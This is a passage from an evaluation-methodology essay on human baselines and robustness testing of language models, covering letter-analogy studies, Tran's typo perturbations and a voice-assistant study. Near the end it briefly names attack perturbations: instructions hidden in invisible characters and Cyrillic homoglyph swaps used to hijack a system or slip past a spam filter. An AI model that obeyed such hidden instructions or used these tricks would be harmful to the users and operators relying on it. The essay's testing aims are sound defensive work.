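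The same baseline can show that the premise fails. Lewis and Mitchell also tested letter problems that combine several changes, such as reversing the target and doubling each letter. With three such changes, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 scored 19.5%, and neither did much worse in shuffled alphabets than in the ordinary one. Most people could not solve these problems in any alphabet, so the results cannot show that a competent person copes with an unfamiliar one.

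Good human scores also help to confirm that the items are valid. Hodel and West use their students' scores this way, and argue that comparing a model with people can neither prove nor refute an ability. They point out that adults would probably beat children on these problems, but that would not mean that children cannot reason about new problems. Similarly, a model may do worse than people because it counts badly, and a model that does equally well may be using a different method.

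The comparison is fair only if people and models have similar help. Hodel and West showed their students an example problem with the shuffled alphabet before the test, but GPT-3 had no such practice. Given how much worked examples helped GPT-4 in base 9, this could explain part of the difference. A fairer test would give both the same examples and the same chance to write out their working.

How a model compares with people also depends on which people were tested. On the unaltered simple letter problems, Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better than the students in the 2023 study, so the same model could look worse than people in one study and equal to them in the other.

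Finally, people are not always the right standard. Most people would struggle to add long numbers in base 9, but a calculator that failed at it would still be faulty. Wu and colleagues similarly say that imitating human intelligence need not be the main goal of a language model. If a developer promises that a model handles any number base, errors in base 9 count as failures even if people make them too.

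### Accidental edits and deliberate ones

Tran gives twelve examples in which a small edit to a school science question changed a model's answer from right to wrong. The edits were typos, repeated letters, doubled spaces and confused words, all of which a user might make by accident. In one example, changing "of" to "off" in "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" changed the model's answer from wind to snow. In another, doubled spaces in a question about which object is opaque changed the answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

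People would answer these questions as before, so the critic's argument applies well. But Tran chose the examples to illustrate the problem, and they do not show how common it is. The average changes in accuracy over all 1,172 questions are much less dramatic:

| Edit | Change in accuracy (points) | Net loss in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | −2.30 | 27 |
| Repeated letters | −1.88 | 22 |
| Confused words | −0.85 | 10 |
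| Doubled spaces | −0.34 | 4 |

Some of the instability cancels out in these averages. When words were confused, about 50 of each model's answers changed. If all of them moved between right and wrong, a net loss of ten correct answers means that about 30 became wrong and 20 became right.

To estimate the effect on users, a tester also needs to know how often each kind of edit occurs:

expected loss = Σ sₖ × dₖ

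Here sₖ is the share of users' questions that contain edit k, and dₖ is the drop that the edit causes. If 20% of questions contained typos like those in the test, the expected loss from typos would be 0.20 × 2.30, or about half a point.

The typos in the test also have to resemble the ones users make. One of Tran's examples is "Whaft best describeSS skin?", which has worse typos than most people would leave in a question. The study took the most probable answer choice as the model's answer instead of having the model write a reply, so a chatbot's users might see a different number of errors.

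Results on edited text can overstate how badly a model would do with real users. In an earlier study, *NATURE*, Alfonso-Hermelo, Rashid and colleagues (2021) edited commands to voice assistants to imitate speech, using filler words, synonyms and words that sound alike. Accuracy fell by up to 40%. People do say "like" and "actually", but the program edited every command. For one of the two edited test sets, it also chose the edit that made another model least confident in the right answer. Results on that set are better evidence about whether someone can make a model fail deliberately than about how it would do with real users.

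Some of the edits also changed the request. For example, "Add tune to sxsw fresh playlist" became "play tune to sxsw fresh playlist". When 14 researchers checked 120 edited commands, they judged the original intent label reasonable for 86% to 89% of them, compared with about 98% of a hand-picked set of unedited commands. Some of the errors may therefore have been reasonable answers to the changed request.

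Eight of the perturbations in Tran's library are outside its definition of a robustness test, including ones that hide instructions in invisible characters. No user would add these by accident, so they don't measure how a system performs in ordinary use, but they are useful for testing whether an attacker can take control of it.

Replacing a Latin "a" with an identical-looking Cyrillic one is a less obvious case. Tran counts it as an edit a real user could produce because the text looks the same, but hardly anyone would type it by accident. People's accuracy would not change, but only because they cannot see the edit, so this does not show that they can handle something the model cannot. A drop in the model's accuracy still matters to anyone running a spam filter, because a spammer can make the swap on purpose.
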